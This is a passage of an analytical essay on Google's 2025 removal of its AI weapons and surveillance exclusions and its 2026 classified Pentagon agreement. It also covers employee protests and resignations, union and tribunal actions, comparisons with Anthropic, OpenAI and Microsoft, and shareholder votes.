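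In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, complained that Google's new commitments were vague. It gave as an example of an "imprecise" commitment the promise to create AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". That promise appears in the blog post, not in the principles, but the complaint applies equally to the principles. EPIC also noted that the revision came shortly after President Trump had overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety.

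Google staff objected to the process as well as the result. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, said the company had dropped its commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Corporate War Machine'*. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign group that organises Google workers against Project Nimbus, published *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025) a week after the change. It described the restrictions on weapons and surveillance as concessions that executives had made to the Maven protesters and had now taken back. It noted that Google had cut its diversity programmes in the same week, and said the head of personnel had told staff that those cuts would protect government contracts from "risk". The group inferred that Google had removed the restrictions for a similar reason, to win military work. This is plausible,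 but the remark was about the diversity programmes.

No Tech for Apartheid also asked whether Google would move from selling militaries its standard technology to building custom AI for them. The exclusions restricted custom work the most, because reviewers can judge the purpose of a system built to order, so removing them matters most for that work.

Former employees disagreed about how much was lost. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, that the deletion erased the work of many people at the company and that Google would "probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people". Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California at San Diego, thought little had been lost. She told Tiku and De Vynck that the original principles had also promised to respect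 international law and human rights, "but we've seen those limits routinely broken by ...". She saw the episode as a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises".

### The case for the change

Supporters mostly argued that the old ban was wrong to begin with. Greg Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Nextgov that Google had made "a fabulous decision" and should have made it years earlier. "Helping to protect America is ethical," he said. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher at Syracuse University who works on AI ethics, considered the original ban "overly zealous". He said that military and surveillance technologies are not unethical as such, and that supporting national security in the right way is arguably the ethical thing to do.

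Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies for the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that it made sense for Google to update its policy "to reflect the new reality". He said this was because AI was increasingly important to the US military and the government had worked with technology companies to understand how to use it responsibly.

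Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reportedly approved of the change too. DeepLearning.AI's article *Google Joins AI Peers In Military Work* called the use of AI in warfare one of the hardest ethical questions of our time. It argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves and that their citizens should support the people who take risks to protect them. It added that other companies had done the work while Google stayed out, and that "refusing to engage with it doesn't make the risks go away". This is a good reply to the claim that a refusal by Google keeps AI out of war, but a weaker one to the view that a company should not take part in abuses itself, even if others will.

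Nextgov argued that the Pentagon must be the main regulator of how the US military uses AI in combat, because no single company can be. It noted that the Defense Department had drafted its own ethics principles in 2019, partly in response to the Maven revolt, and it considered them far more comprehensive than those of most Silicon Valley companies. There are good reasons to leave military policy to a government that voters can remove. But Google sells to many governments, and the Pentagon's principles do not restrain foreign police forces. The UN Guiding Principles also do not let a company leave human rights to the state.

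Allen, Himmelreich and Horowitz defended military and national security work. In the remarks published by Nextgov and by Tiku and De Vynck, none of them argued that Google should be free to build technologies whose purpose is to violate human rights. Google could have met all their objections and kept the human rights clause by deleting the weapons entry and perhaps rewriting the surveillance entry.

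### Whether the change was one of substance

The best argument that the change was cosmetic is that the human rights clause had done so little. Google never publicly cited it as the reason for a refusal, and the clause did not keep the company out of Nimbus. Google alone decided what the clause meant, as it now does with "align with". Anyone who shares Irani's view of the old promises would have little reason to expect that rewording one of them will change Google's conduct much.

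But in 2018 Google promised to refuse requests like the interior ministry's first one. Under the 2025 principles, Google can decide after weighing the ministry's benefits against the marchers' losses. That is a substantive change, even if few governments would be so open about their aims. An employee who objected to such a project could once have pointed to a rule. Now the employee has to persuade reviewers that the harm is large enough to reject the project, and the people selling it will have estimates of its benefits ready.

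The deletion is also hard to explain if Google meant to change nothing, because a company that never intends to build tools for human rights abuse loses almost no business by saying so. Google may have wanted a short document of general aims, in which a list of prohibitions looked out of place. It may also have wanted fewer sentences that employees, journalists or investors could accuse it of breaking. Neither explanation requires a plan to violate human rights, but in both cases the public lost a commitment it could check Google's conduct against.

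The new wording could still prove stronger in practice than the old. If "due diligence" meant human rights due diligence in the UN sense, it would cover the ordinary cloud sales that the 2018 clause mostly missed. In 2026 the head of Google's human rights policy team told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the team advises product staff on possible human rights impacts and carries out and oversees human rights due diligence.

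However, the principles do not commit Google to that standard. They do not mention the UN Guiding Principles, promise to publish any findings, or specify what Google must do if it learns that a customer intends abuse. Markey and the other senators asked Google to explain in detail, by 7 March 2025, how it would uphold the new human rights wording. That wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company policies.

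## After the rewrite: the Pentagon agreement, staff protest and investor votes

### The agreement of 27 April 2026

On Monday 27 April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense (renamed the Department of War by President Trump) use its AI for classified work. A person familiar with the matter put the signing at 4 p.m., according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms on 28 April, and on 1 May the department listed Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks.

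The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Work on classified networks includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The two sides agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the US or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". However, the agreement gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

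The contract says "should not", which is much weaker than "shall not". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, said in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that the phrase "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". He added that Google appears to be required to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose, and that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. It is also unclear whether the contract's words about human oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the contract does not even discourage mass surveillance that a person supervises.

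Google told Reuters that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It said that providing API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to its commercial models, on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a binding promise would have restricted it little, but would also have given a supplier some say over military operations, which the Pentagon was unwilling to accept.

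### Lawful use and human rights

A lawful-use term requires the customer to follow the law as the customer interprets it. It covers only legality, one of the four tests in the surveillance framework that Google was piloting in 2022. The other three were legitimacy, necessity and proportionality.

For example, US agencies can buy data from brokers and have an AI system combine it into detailed profiles of individuals. Legal experts told Nolan that this is in practice mass surveillance of Americans, and that it is currently legal despite the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A reviewer applying human rights law would also ask whether the agency needed to profile all these people and whether a less intrusive method would work, but a contractor that has agreed to any lawful purpose has no basis for raising those questions.

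The gap is wider for people outside the United States. Human rights law protects their privacy too, but when the US ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that the covenant's main articles would not be directly enforceable in American courts, and it has long maintained that the covenant does not bind it abroad. The contract's wording on surveillance also covers only "domestic" surveillance.

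Governments also dispute what the law permits. US forces had killed 215 people in strikes on boats off Venezuela by late June 2026, according to Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who campaigned against the agreement. The US government says the strikes are legal, but Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in October 2025 that they violated international human rights law. Google has no veto, so in a dispute like this the government would decide what Google's AI may do.

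The term rules out torture and war crimes, since American law prohibits them. But companies' responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles matters most when a government's lawyers have approved something that human rights bodies condemn.

The 2018 principles would have made the agreement much harder to justify, because Google could hardly promise not to deploy AI for weapons or abusive surveillance while letting a military decide whether to use it for those purposes. The human rights clause would have added little, since a general-purpose model has no abusive purpose. Google might still have signed, as it had accepted a similar term in Project Nimbus while the exclusion list was in force.

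### Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Anthropic refused a lawful-use term in February 2026 because it wanted to keep the restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in its existing Pentagon contract. In response, the Pentagon told the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Nolan. Anthropic went to court, where a judge later described the designation as illegal retaliation against free speech.

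OpenAI announced an agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It accepted "all lawful use" but said its contract protected the same limits. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google's contract has no such guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other provisions might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought Google's terms were "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

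Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence that an AI company can keep a limit when its most powerful customer objects, though with serious consequences for the company. Its limits were easy to defend in public because they named two specific uses. But they did not let Anthropic see what the military was doing. Turner pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive still did not know what role, if any, the company's Claude model had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

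None of these disputes centered on a promise to follow human rights law, and the companies word such promises differently. Google says its oversight should align with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Microsoft's human rights statement goes further, committing the company to the UN Guiding Principles and to human rights due diligence. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, said that human rights were paramount to the company's mission and that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when writing the principles it used to train Claude in 2023, but those principles applied to the model's answers and not to the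 company's choice of customers.

### The staff protest

Just before Google signed the Pentagon agreement, more than 600 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse classified AI contracts. About a thousand had signed within a week, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan. In 2018 a petition with about 4,000 signatures helped end Google's work on Project Maven, but this time Google kept the contract.

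Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that staff had lost influence because layoffs had made them easier to replace and because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. Many employees also did not know about the deal. Transformer reported that Google never announced it internally and that staff learned of it by sharing news stories in group chats.

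Earlier in the year, employees may have had more effect on the Pentagon than on Google. Turner says he gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, and persuaded him to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the brief and the memory of Maven had made some officials wary of relying on Google, because they feared the company might back out again. Their wariness may have delayed the agreement but did not prevent it.

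Four employees who resigned publicly gave different reasons for leaving. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, announced his departure in June, saying that Google's management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026). He is a pacifist and had decided long ago not to work for militaries that wage offensive war, according to Business Today (2026). He also complained that nobody inside the company was debating the deal. His objection to working for such militaries would apply to almost any contract with the US military, however careful its terms.

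Turner accepted that Google might do some classified work, but he wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons and on profiling people in bulk, and he left after Google signed the agreement without them. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, stayed until October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for responsible use of AI in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

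Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, stopped work the day after news of the agreement broke and resigned on 20 October. She objected to Google's contracts with both the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would "have a net positive impact on society". She spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. Breese reported that in early November a Google executive told UK staff the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticise it.

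### The union and the tribunal claim

In May 2026, staff at DeepMind's London office also sought formal bargaining power by asking Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 employees. In a ballot of CWU members at DeepMind, 98% supported the request, according to Computer Weekly. Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been "no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true because the CWU polled only its own members, so the 98% figure can't be used to work out how many of the 1,000 employees agreed.

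The workers wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI and to restore its commitment not to make AI for weapons or surveillance. Google refused voluntary recognition later that month but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The CWU welcomed the offer. Recognition would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions, mainly over pay and working conditions, but would not give them a veto over its choice of customers.

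A dismissed DeepMind engineer is suing Google in a UK employment tribunal. The engineer had used internal forums, email and flyers to challenge Google's services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, and had helped organise a petition to bring back the old ban, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026).

The claim has two main parts, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. The engineer says Google broke whistleblower protections by dismissing them for warning the company about its obligations to prevent genocide. The engineer also alleges that Google discriminated against them for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure reveals a breach of a legal obligation and is in the public interest, so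 the engineer does not have to prove that Google broke international law. A win would protect employees who raise such concerns, but it would not require Google to act on them.

### Google's answers

On the day Google signed the agreement, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote in an internal newsletter that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but he did not mention the agreement. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Walker answered the staff letter on Tuesday. In a memo to employees, Google said that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan complained that the memo still did not explicitly acknowledge the contract.

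Google also told the press that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Pointing to other companies is a reasonable commercial defence, especially after what happened to Anthropic. It is less persuasive on human rights, because under the UN standard each company is responsible for its own sales.

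In October, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles, and that employees have ways to raise concerns, according to EconoTimes. Google has not published a review of the Pentagon agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers considered human rights separately or only weighed them against the benefits to national security.

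### Turner's argument and Hassabis's defence

In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, writing as turntrout, argued that such a review is not a principle. He described a principle as a commitment someone makes in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits look large. He saw the benefit-risk test as a rule to decide each case when it arises, and said that nobody can violate such a rule.

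This is slightly too strong, because Google would violate the test if it sold a system whose harms it knew outweighed its benefits. But only Google sees its estimates of harm and benefit, and it can revise them until the project passes. An employee could have used the deleted exclusions to challenge a project without knowing those estimates.

Turner's other objection is that Google cannot weigh the risks of uses it cannot see, because the Pentagon will not tell the company when it has used Gemini to help choose a bombing target. Managers reassured staff that the deal provided only API access, but Turner suspected that Gemini would run on servers inside the military's network, with no connection back to Google. This is plausible, because Google Cloud had said in May 2025 that customers could use Gemini at secret and top secret levels, and that its air-gapped equipment, which is cut off from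 outside networks, had authorisation for secret military work. But Google's statement to Reuters referred to access "including on Google infrastructure", so some of the work may run on machines that Google operates.

Google can still roughly estimate the risks before it signs, because it knows the customer's record and what the military does on classified networks. Sellers of general-purpose products often have to judge risks on that sort of evidence. But Google probably cannot check its estimate afterwards. Human rights due diligence depends on such checks and on leverage, and under this contract Google may never discover an abuse and has no veto if it does.

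Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, told staff that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replied that this could not be true, because Hassabis had co-written the post introducing the 2025 text, which dropped the prohibitions. Hassabis is right about the benefit-risk test, but most of the dropped prohibitions had applied regardless of that test's result.

In a separate case, Google reportedly stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which gives Hassabis some support. Turner agreed that this suggests the reviews can stop some projects. But he replied that reviewers can recognise a drone contract as weapons work, while they can't tell from a lawful-use agreement whether later uses will involve weapons. His reply is convincing, and it fits the earlier record, in which Google's reviews had more effect on particular products than on broad sales of general-purpose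 services.

Turner had proposed an alternative in a 25-page document that set out contract language and a seven-member review body. Google's chief scientist would appoint the members, and two seats would go to the cloud business. The body could only advise and could delay a contract by at most ten days, but if executives overrode it, Google's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. By Turner's account, Hassabis referred the document to two senior policy officials, and Google signed the agreement before they had evaluated it. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. Google would then have had to walk away, as Anthropic did. Hassabis has doubted that governance boards work, saying one "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". Turner answered that executives face the same crunch, with less transparency and more money at stake.

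The two senior scientists whom Turner lobbied have both left the posts they held then. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory day to day and reports to Pichai. Dean left Google to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Alphabet is one of its founding investors. Hassabis and Dean had both signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner praised Dean's departure as consistent with that pledge, but Dean has not publicly connected it with the Pentagon agreement.

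### The investor votes

Shareholders have also asked Alphabet for more oversight, with little success. At the 2025 annual meeting, four months after Google removed the exclusion list, a proposal on human rights due diligence in conflict zones won about 4.5% of the vote. A 2026 proposal on the board's oversight of AI won about 3.7%. Alphabet's board urged shareholders to reject both.

The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of a class of shares that carries ten votes each. This gives them just over half of all votes, although they own a much smaller part of the company, so other investors cannot pass a proposal that both men oppose.

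But these proposals would have failed anyway. If Page and Brin voted against them, support among the remaining votes was about 10% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. Most outside investors evidently agreed with the board, or did not care enough to oppose it. The low totals also make it harder to try again, because the federal rules in force in 2025 let a company keep a proposal off the ballot for three years if it had won less than 5% at its first vote.
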